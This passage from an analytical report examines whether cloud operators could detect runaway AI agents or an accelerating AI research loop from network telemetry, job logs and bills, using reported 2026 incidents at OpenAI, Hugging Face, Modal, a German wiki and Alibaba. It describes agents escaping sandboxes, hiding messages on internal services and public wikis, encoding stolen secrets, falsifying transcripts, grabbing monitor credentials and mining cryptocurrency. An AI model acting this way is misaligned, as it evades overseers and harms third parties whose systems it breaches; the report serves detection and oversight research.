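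The costs and the traces also end up in different places. In Symantec's case, the hijacked model would plan on one victim's computer while the tools attacked others and mined on their machines. Each victim's host would have traces of only its own part, and the operators' bill might show almost nothing.

Even when mining is obvious, the records may not show how it began. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a miner on a rented machine that a company used as a gateway to AI models. Network records showed many login attempts before the mining began, but not whether any succeeded.

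### Where do the labels come from?

Fraud systems improve because victims complain. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank may reverse it (a *chargeback*), and the merchant can then label the purchase as fraud and train a classifier on it. A cloud customer billed for machines that someone else created will usually complain too. Since cryptocurrency mining on rented machines is profitable only if someone else covers the cost, most successful mining eventually produces a victim and a labelled case.

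Runaway research has no source of labels comparable to disputed charges. If a tenant's agents go beyond their instructions but stay within the tenant's normal budget, the tenant pays the invoice without disputing it. The tenant's staff may never discover what happened, and if they do, they have little reason to tell the cloud company.

Missing complaints can also put wrong labels in a classifier's training data. Many systems treat an undisputed account as innocent, so any runaways that nobody noticed would become examples of good behaviour. The same problem occurs with mining. Park and colleagues mention WatchDog, mining malware that ran undetected for two years, during which its victims' records would have carried no fraud label.

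An operator with only a handful of known cases can't reliably measure how well a detector works. If its detector caught all five of five confirmed runaways, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, because a detector with that rate would catch all five about one time in 20. All five might also have come from the same AI developer or the same kind of task, in which case the operator would learn little about detecting other runaways.

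Operators could create labelled cases by asking a tenant to run a large group of agents in a controlled exercise, which would also show whether billing and login records change. But the agents would be authorised, so the exercise could test for a runaway's scale and speed more easily than for its lack of authorisation. Spending-anomaly detection doesn't need labels because it only checks whether the customer's behaviour has changed.

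Existing fraud systems should be better at catching agents that steal. If agents mined cryptocurrency, as the experimental agent ROME did at Alibaba, they could set off some of the same alarms as a human thief. Stolen cards and hijacked accounts would also produce complaints.

An agent population that pays its bills is much harder to catch, whether it uses its owner's budget or money it earned by selling services. Its payments would arrive on time, its logins would be consistent, and it would rent more computing as it grew. A fraud system trained on chargebacks would probably rate it as a low-risk customer.

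## What did telemetry show when agent populations broke their limits in 2026?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on computing that OpenAI had assigned to them, so a fraud-detection system would have found no fraud. Other kinds of telemetry raised alarms in that incident and in two others, one involving a model in training at Alibaba and the other a group of agents that filled a German wiki with messages. Because nobody staged these incidents, they are the closest thing to a field test of detection.

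An alarm means only that something has departed from a pattern or broken a rule. To respond well, people also need to know whether agents caused it, whose agents they are, and whether anyone responsible authorized their activity. In most of these cases, finding this out took much longer than noticing the signal.

### The port sweep of 27 June

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet, but let agents install software from Artifactory, a shared package service inside its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking for a copy of a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

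Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it, but agents kept using the board.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged a *port sweep*, in which a program tries the numbered entry points of one machine after another to see which respond. Sweeps are fairly easy to spot in flow records because they produce many brief connections. Responders traced this one to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

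A port sweep is weak evidence of trouble when it comes from a hacking test. Suppose 90% of well-behaved hacking tests sweep ports, and every runaway one does. A sweep then raises the odds of a runaway by only 11%. If the sweep came from machines training a translation model, where perhaps one well-behaved run in 1,000 sweeps ports, it would multiply the odds by 1,000.

Besides the alarm, the responders knew that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages and using a shared service to get further into the network. They misjudged how serious this was, and a more accurate port-sweep detector would not have helped. The alarm came within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access to Artifactory the previous evening. The agents kept that access for about eight more days.

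### An outage, then two weeks without an alarm

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. The outage, though a crude signal, led to a more thorough response than the port sweep had. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders found unauthorised accounts and settings. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running early the next day. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

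The responders had fixed the break-in without dealing with its cause. According to OpenAI, the leaders of detection and response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered, although the staff who investigated the port sweep had identified the board a week earlier. Less than two days after the replacement came online, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they set up a new board, where they wrote messages as directory names.

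Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They warn that their data missed a small fraction of the activity and that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the data.

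These figures work out at about 550 messages an hour, all sent through a service meant for delivering software. Counting new directories might have exposed the board, though ordinary installations probably create directories too. OpenAI's network controls also blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, before the agent found another way out. A blocked attempt can be a useful signal, but OpenAI doesn't mention that this one alerted anyone. Its report describes no alarm between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face.

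### How Hugging Face noticed

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction, reports 7,677 actions that day, or one every 11 seconds on average. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours, and the last of about 17,600 recovered actions came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

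Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models helped detect the break-in. Security tools at a large company produce many alerts every day, most of them harmless. Hugging Face uses language models to search this telemetry for alerts that deserve attention, and several such alerts together revealed the break-in.

In the later reconstruction, according to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their severity or connect them in time to recognise the full attack. This account and the earlier one may both be true if the system connected the alerts only near the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

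Hugging Face correctly concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but it could not tell whose they were. On 16 July it said it did not know which model had powered them. It thought they might have used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement. The agents were taking a hacking test run by OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards for the test.

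The source would have been hard to identify from network records alone, partly because the agents passed commands through ordinary public websites. As noze points out, these sites have excellent reputations, so an alarm for suspicious destinations would not go off. The agents also encoded their data, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

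Flow records were more useful for measuring the damage. The agents had read one of Hugging Face's internal databases, but flow records showed they had not copied it in bulk. To reconstruct the wider attack, Hugging Face used the agents' own logs from a code sandbox elsewhere, according to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Those logs contained the commands themselves, not just telemetry.

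Hugging Face again used language models to analyse these logs, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

### The cloud in the middle

The code sandbox ran on Modal, a cloud computing provider that Willison (2026) identifies in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Hugging Face's timeline mentions only a third-party provider. A Modal customer had left an application open to the internet without a login. The agents took it over on 9 July and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI dates their first command there to 08:30 UTC, while noze, following Hugging Face's account, gives 04:01.

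OpenAI quotes Modal as saying that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The evidence is consistent with this, since the agents controlled one customer's container and did not break through the barriers that separate it from other customers. An infrastructure operator could miss such an attack because those barriers stay intact. The application also existed to test code, so it was normal for its container to run unfamiliar programs.

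OpenAI's report mentions no alarm at Modal. The container contacted other companies' services, public text-sharing sites and Hugging Face's private network. A host that compared these destinations with the container's past traffic might have noticed a change, but it would probably also have flagged many innocent customers, because programs under test can have good reasons to contact new sites. Even a correct alarm would have pointed first to Modal's customer, whose only mistake was leaving an application open.

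### How two investigations became one

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. On 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, it asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity calls from Artifactory's accounts. A package service like Artifactory probably requests the same few permissions every day, so new requests should stand out. Responders connected the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm.

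During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Agents with such credentials might be able to interfere with the telemetry used to detect them.

At first, OpenAI had no reason to connect the identity calls with the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

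Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These details were much stronger evidence than matching times or traffic volumes, because two unrelated attacks would be very unlikely to involve the same secret credentials. But the companies could see the match only by comparing their findings.

### Spam on a German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents had permission to read the web but not to post on it. On 24 May they began leaving links on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the sequence of events. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of about 77 an hour. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents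 made copies under names that would come last in the alphabet.

Spam was a sensible interpretation, because automated programs often dump links on neglected websites, and it led to the right action, deleting the pages. But it gave the moderator no reason to ask whether the programs belonged to an AI company or were exchanging answers to a test.

On OpenAI's side, a log that sorted requests into reads and writes would have listed the agents' messages as reads, because the wiki's old software accepted edits through requests that normally only read a page. A count of requests by destination might have shown thousands going to one obscure site, but the agents' legitimate research could also have involved many repeat visits.

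Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The Nightingale collective, independent researchers who later investigated, found that people or organisations linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki before the agents stopped. They inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI has not said when it found out. The public learned of the incident on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator's first clean-up. That delay may therefore reflect a decision not to disclose the activity as well as a failure to detect it.

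The researchers began looking for agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They used the AI model Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of website that agents with restricted access might still be able to write to, then searched those. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a news report on their findings, counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. Nolan reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits and that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions. It disputed that they had hacked the site, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

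### More sites, found by their text

Other investigators soon found traces elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six individuals or groups. Many had searched for text or usernames from the German wiki, or for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced activity to addresses at Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses but so do many other customers.

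The volumes varied widely. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a high-school chemistry wiki on which agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, too few for any reasonable traffic limit to catch.

A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of agent visits to the address of a single news item. The visits also left the agents' database queries in a log that anyone could read. Although this telemetry was public, its link to the agents emerged only when an outside researcher went looking.

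Most of the smaller finds are uncertain. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but that much of that activity lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the messages but could not tell which company was running the agents on most of the new sites.

### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

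An earlier incident at Alibaba shows how investigators can trace an alarm to its cause. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training an agent called ROME by having it practise tasks with software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some programs were probing the internal network, and some traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. They then read the model's logs for those episodes and saw that it had started the activity itself, though none of its tasks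 required it.

When alerts coincide with an agent's tool use, the timing can be strong evidence of a link. If the agent uses tools for a tenth of the day, an unrelated alert would coincide with that use one time in ten, but six unrelated alerts would all do so only once in a million. In a large training run, some agent is using tools at almost every moment, so investigators have to match each alert to a particular machine or episode.

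The firewall alerts were also the only clear case in these incidents of a cloud company's own telemetry raising the first alarm. But the cloud and the researchers belonged to the same company, and the researchers had the training records needed to explain the alerts. An unrelated cloud host would have had to ask its tenant for those records, and might have settled on a plausible but wrong explanation, such as a thief mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account.

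### From alarm to explanation

The delays look like this when the time to raise an alarm is separate from the time to understand it:

| Signal | When it appeared | First interpretation | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port sweep at OpenAI | Within 28 hours of the Artifactory takeover | A hacking test that could continue | Unauthorised accounts and settings, 8 days later |
| Outage at OpenAI | 8 days after the takeover | A break-in to one service | Credentials that linked the agents to Hugging Face, about 15 days later |
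| Combined alerts at Hugging Face | Within 58 hours of the breach | Agents run by an unknown attacker | Credentials and an account known to both companies, 7 days later |
| Identity calls at OpenAI | 8 days after the Hugging Face breach | A problem in an evaluation, with no known link to Hugging Face | The same credentials and account, 1 day later |
| Posts on DSEWiki | 9 days after the first post | Spam | Message texts and account names, made public 94 days later |
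| Firewall alerts at Alibaba | Not reported | Bad configuration or an outside intruder | Matching timestamps, then the model's logs; delay not reported |

The useful signals came mostly from networks and identity systems. In the published accounts, the first alarm never came from a chip counter, power meter or invoice. This is unsurprising for OpenAI's agents, because their chips were running evaluations and training that the company had ordered. ROME diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining and raised costs, but the first warning still came from the firewall.

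Telemetry alone rarely explained these events. Investigators usually also needed the text of messages, the agents' logs, or secrets that two companies could compare. An outside operator would seldom have any of these, but it could still prompt a tenant to look for them. That would have been valuable during OpenAI's two weeks without an alarm.

### Would the agents' reasoning have given an earlier warning?

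OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the new message board was about two and a half days old when the breach began, and agents often wrote openly about finding it. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which is far easier to interpret than a port sweep.

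The evidence for the claim is still limited. OpenAI is applying its current monitor to an attack it has already studied, which is easier than recognising a new one. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, so the same monitor might also have paged staff about many harmless runs. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because confirming statements in OpenAI's report was outside their scope.

An earlier alarm might not have stopped the agents either. The port sweep came two weeks before the breach, and staff knew about the message board at the time. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This new rule may therefore matter as much as the monitor. If it had covered the port sweep, staff would probably have paused the run on 27 June.

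The agents' records may also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Nolan reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

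People who read the agents' reasoning can still disagree about what it means. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face looking for solutions to their test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Network records could hardly have settled that question, but the answer was not needed to justify stopping the run, since both purposes were outside the assigned task.

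Chain-of-thought monitoring would have helped only OpenAI. Hugging Face and Modal had no access to the agents' reasoning during the attack, and neither did the volunteer who looked after the German wiki.

### Only the populations that people found

Like the Unit 42 break-ins, these incidents cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar groups of agents went unnoticed. The known groups were often conspicuous because they overloaded a service, broke into a company that investigated, or wrote on public websites under names that included "OpenAI".

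The number of websites is uncertain. Satter and Seetharaman report that one researcher counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and the Nightingale collective counted 23. "We have no idea how much is out there," said Sydney Von Arx, a member of the collective.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* animals, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. If the lists of 18 and 23 websites had 15 in common, the estimated total would be about 28 sites. With only 10 in common, it would be about 41.

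Even the higher estimate could be far too low, because the searches were not independent. Many investigators started from the same names and phrases on the German wiki, so they would tend to miss the same sites. They would also miss agents that used different names, worked on different questions or communicated somewhere private. OpenAI's first message board lasted 54 days inside the company's own network, where no outside volunteer could have found it.

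## Could an accelerating research loop be recognised from scheduling and spending?

Investigators did not report agents speeding up AI research in any of the 2026 incidents, so detection of the second target, the accelerating research loop, has not been tested in the field. An operator has to work out in advance how such a loop might change its job logs and bills. Those logs and bills are also its best records for checking the last two of the five claims, that the agents are doing AI research and that the research is getting faster.

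### The loop in a job log

A scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines, and when. Its log records each job's start, end and size, and typically also when it was submitted and whether it succeeded. Suppose the host runs the scheduler itself and so can read this log.

Research on a cluster repeats four steps: propose an experiment, launch it, evaluate the result, and relaunch with a change. An agent working through them at night might produce these invented entries:

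| Submitted | Ended | Chips | Status | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | 02:51 | 8 | Completed | The agent trains a small model with a new setting |
| 02:51 | 02:54 | 1 | Completed | A script tests the model |
| 02:58 | 03:02 | 8 | Failed | The agent tries a change, but its code has a bug |
| 03:04 | 03:46 | 8 | Completed | The agent fixes the bug and relaunches |
| 03:46 | 03:49 | 1 | Completed | The script tests the second model |

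A real log would lack the last column and have no entry for proposing an experiment. That step would appear only as a gap of a few minutes while the agent generates the proposal, perhaps on another company's chips.

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a loop of this kind to measure how well AI models choose experiments. One model, the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the result, and the Researcher then chose the next experiment. A run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to take the Researcher's place under the same limits, so total chip time would be a poor way to tell whether a person or a model was choosing the experiments.

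Human and AI researchers worked differently in ways that a scheduler could log. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human runs began by repeating the same training to measure how much the results varied. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, bundled several training runs together, and seldom cancelled any except to fix a bug. But these may be the habits of one model in one set-up. When Jaffe and Sherburn made another model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it began listing the conditions under which it would cancel one.

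### Five signs and their innocent causes

| Possible sign | Why a loop might cause it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| More launches per hour | Agents launch jobs without waiting for staff | One command that starts hundreds of experiments |
| Less time between a result and the next job | Nobody has to read the result first | A script that tests each saved copy of a model, or a shorter queue |
| No dip at night or at weekends | Agents don't go home | A backlog of jobs, or staff in several time zones |
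| Many small runs before a large one | Agents test ideas cheaply first | Normal caution before an expensive run |
| More inference relative to training | Agents use inference to think | A popular product, or staff who have taken up coding agents |

The third sign depends on whether the operator counts submission times or start times. On a busy cluster, jobs that staff submit on Friday afternoon may start at any hour of the weekend, so start times might not show that staff had gone home, though submission times still would.

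The last sign is already common where people direct the work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That is a doubling about every five weeks, all from employees using their employer's tools.

A single innocent event could also produce all five signs. A tenant that buys software for running experiments automatically would launch more jobs, at shorter intervals and at all hours, and most of them would probably be small. If the software relies on an AI model, inference would rise as well. An operator that treated the signs as five independent pieces of evidence would badly overstate its case.

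### What ordinary research looks like

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives a baseline from before coding agents were common. It covers job logs from March to August 2023 at Acme, the data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory. OpenAI didn't release Codex until April 2025, so the logs are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how machine-like ordinary research already was.

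Acme had two clusters for developing language models, Seren with 2,288 chips and Kalos with 2,416. The median job in each lasted two minutes. About 40% of jobs failed, and staff or scripts may have relaunched many of them. The tenant in the running example, whose jobs start every few minutes and mostly finish within an hour, would not have looked unusual on either cluster.

Seren logged about 664,000 jobs that used its chips, or 150 an hour, while Kalos logged about 20,000, or fewer than five an hour. That is a 33-fold difference between two clusters that belonged to the same laboratory and had nearly the same number of chips. An operator could not set a sensible alarm for launches per hour without knowing what each cluster was for.

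The kind of work that makes up most jobs can also use very little chip time. In Kalos, tests of models made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of the chip time. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of the chip time. A loop that ran thousands of extra tests could therefore greatly increase the number of jobs while adding little to spending.

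Many small runs before a large one are normal too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much AI developers spend on the run that produces a released model, as a share of all their spending on computing for research and development:

| Developer | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
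| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. The estimates are rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million.

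These shares measure something different from the 94% for pretraining at Kalos, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. Denain and Wu count only the successful final runs behind released models. Kalos was a single cluster that reserved most of its chips for pretraining, and its figure includes failed runs. An operator that used either figure as its baseline for normal activity would find the other suspicious.

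### A trend test

Since the level of activity varies so much between tenants, an operator might do better to look at growth. It could count each tenant's launches every week and check whether the count rises faster than ordinary growth would explain. Whether this works depends on how noisy the counts are and how fast innocent tenants grow. Suppose that:

- the logarithm of weekly launches scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.20, so a typical week is about 20% too high or too low;
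- an ordinary tenant's launches triple in a year;
- a loop's launches double every 13 weeks, which makes them 16 times as high after a year.

The tripling is a guess based on spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

Taking natural logarithms turns steady growth into a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate:

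- Ordinary tenant: ln 3 ÷ 52 = 0.021 per week
- Loop: ln 2 ÷ 13 = 0.053 per week
- Difference: 0.032 per week

The operator fits a line to *n* weeks of data. The standard error of its slope, which is the typical error that the noise causes, is 0.20 × √(12 ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)). This shrinks quickly as *n* grows, because a longer line is harder to tilt by accident. A common rule is to wait until the difference is at least three standard errors:

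| Weeks of data | Standard error of slope | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 0.015 | 2.2 |
| 17 | 0.010 | 3.3 |
| 26 | 0.005 | 6.2 |
| 52 | 0.002 | 17.4 |

The operator needs about 17 weeks to tell the loop from an ordinary tenant. By then, the loop's launches have grown about 2.5-fold and the ordinary tenant's about 1.4-fold. The operator would need longer if busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, as they do before a deadline. If half of each week's deviation carried over into the next, it would need about 22 weeks.

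Four or five months might be acceptable, but the calculation assumes that every innocent tenant grows at the same rate. If their growth rates instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 a week, about two-thirds of them would grow by between 6% and 750% a year, a wide but not absurd range for AI companies. The loop's growth rate would then be only 0.032 ÷ 0.02 = 1.6 standard deviations above the average. If innocent tenants' growth rates follow a bell curve, about 5% of them would grow at least as fast as the loop. Waiting longer wouldn't reduce that share, because the operator would measure each tenant's growth more precisely but innocent tenants would still differ just as much.

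Even that may be optimistic. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by the value of the agents' work at list prices. That growth rate is about three times that of the loop in the example, which doubles every 13 weeks. Launches may grow more slowly than agent use, but authorised work can clearly grow faster than the loop.

An operator could compare each tenant with its own past, much as spending-anomaly detectors do, to avoid differences between tenants. A tenant that has always grown quickly would then raise no alarm. On the same assumptions, the operator would need about 21 weeks of records from before a change in pace and 21 from after. But innocent tenants also change pace when they raise money, launch a product or buy a new tool. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that the July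 break-in led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks. A trend line that began during such a pause would show a surge when the work resumed.

A loop whose doubling time kept shrinking would be easier to spot, because its growth would curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. The operator would still have to rule out the possibility that a tenant's staff were adopting agents at an increasing rate.

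### Better results from the same chips

The trend test looks for extra computing. The main objection to it, and to any test based on bills, is that a loop may not need any:

1. AI research advances through better ideas and better-chosen experiments, as well as through more computing.
2. AI systems can improve the ideas and the choices while the number of chips stays the same.
3. Job logs and bills record how much computing a tenant used, but not what it learned.
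4. A research loop can therefore accelerate while the bill stays the same.

A more capable model does not always need a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training computation for each full generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A cloud host that looked for better models only in larger runs would have missed GPT-5, although Epoch AI expects training computation to start growing again.

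Using models has become cheaper as well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tenant that spent $10,000 a month on an AI service could buy 13 times as much work of the same standard a year later for the same bill. The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also point out that competition may explain part of the fall, so a lower price doesn't always mean the model used less computing.

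The best evidence for the second premise is Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment. They calculated how much chip time each model needed to match the best human attempt at a task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could match their 40-hour result with about 17 hours of chip time. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. But among leading models this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which happens to be the pace of the loop in the trend test. The chip budget was 40 hours throughout, so an operator watching only that budget would have seen no growth.

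The experiment doesn't show that such a loop exists. None of the results went into building the next model. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring speed, doubled only every 14.6 months, and that growth did not accelerate. The tasks also gave quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

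"Better ideas" may also overstate what the models produced. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The models had become better at tuning and combining known methods. The objection still holds, because a well-chosen combination of old ideas saves as much chip time as a new idea with the same effect.

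A job log shows how many experiments a tenant runs, but that number can be a poor guide to progress, so it is weak evidence against the third premise. In one comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn had a single agent do the work of both Researcher and Coder. It launched about three times as many training runs as the pair did, so an operator counting launches would have judged it the faster researcher, but its efficiency was statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

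A cloud bill may not show that AI has replaced people. An average attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, most of it salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. But the cloud host would have earned at most $100 from either attempt, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for the chip.

### Would the experiments give it away?

A defender of telemetry can reply that a research loop must still run experiments to test its ideas, however clever its agents become, and that faster research should at least shorten the time between experiments.

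Researchers disagree about how much testing an idea needs. Epoch AI notes that it often takes a lot of computing to find out whether a method still works at large scale, but also that laboratories with few chips have made important advances, such as DeepSeek's more efficient training methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the economists Whitfill and Wu, who argue that thinking and computing complement each other in frontier experiments, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. It also cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI progress. By contrast, Eth and Davidson explore a loop in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating.

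If the sceptics are right, a loop would soon need more chips, and its bills would rise. If they are wrong, it could keep accelerating on the chips it has, which would make it both more dangerous and harder to detect from its bills. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model, the probability of a runaway acceleration through better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

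A loop running on a fixed number of busy chips can launch more jobs only by making them smaller. Chips in Acme's two clusters were typically 97% and 99% busy, which leaves little spare capacity. If launches doubled every 13 weeks on such a cluster, the average job's chip time would have to halve every 13 weeks. This would be visible in a job log but not in a bill. Jobs also shrink for ordinary reasons. The average job in a Microsoft cluster in 2017 lasted 12.8 times as long as the average at Acme in 2023. If the two are comparable, job length fell by roughly a third each year. Halving every 13 weeks would be much faster, so it would be a reason to ask the tenant about it.

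Agents that choose their experiments better need not launch more of them. An agent that is twice as efficient may run the same number of jobs and learn twice as much, or run half as many and spend less.

The second part of the reply, about turnaround, works better at first. Suppose an experiment takes 6 hours on the chips, and staff then take 18 hours to read the result, sleep and launch the next one:

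| Who chooses the next experiment | Running | Choosing | Experiments per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 hours | 18 hours | 7 |
| Agents | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 26 |
| Agents that think twice as fast | 6 hours | 15 minutes | 27 |

The change from staff to agents is obvious, because the number of experiments nearly quadruples. The next improvement adds only 4%, which would disappear in the week-to-week noise. An operator can therefore use turnaround to tell when agents take over choosing experiments, but not whether they keep getting better at it. It would see one jump and then a plateau, as it would if a tenant bought a good automation tool and never improved it.

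Even the jump may be invisible on a large cluster. Researchers usually run many experiments at once, so the chips stay busy while people think. A job log also doesn't link a new job to the result that prompted it. On the Seren cluster, where a new job arrived every 24 seconds on average, some job would follow every result almost immediately, whether people or an AI chose the experiments. The jump is most useful as a sign when a small tenant used to run one experiment at a time.

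### Measuring automation from inside

AI companies have far better data on this than their hosts do. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how much AI research AI systems are doing, and of what this does to progress and to human oversight. Some of the measures have a rough counterpart outside the company:

| Inside measure | Outside counterpart | What the outside version misses |
|---|---|---|
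| Scores on tests of AI research skill | Published benchmark results | Models that the company keeps to itself |
| Computation needed for a given capability | Estimates from public scores and training runs | Whether people or AI made the improvement |
| Number of researchers | Professional networking profiles | How much each of them contributes |
| How computing divides among training, experiments and inference | Workload classification, or estimates from spending | Whether the inference serves staff or customers |
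| Computing as a share of research spending | Company accounts, or the host's own bills | Salaries, and bills from other hosts |

An infrastructure operator could contribute to the last two. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing towards *internal* inference, meaning a company's own use of its models, and suggest comparing this with the inference that serves customers. If both grow together, the company may just be growing. The operator can't easily tell internal inference from customer inference, because it lacks the agents' logs, which Chan and colleagues suggest classifying to help sort the work.

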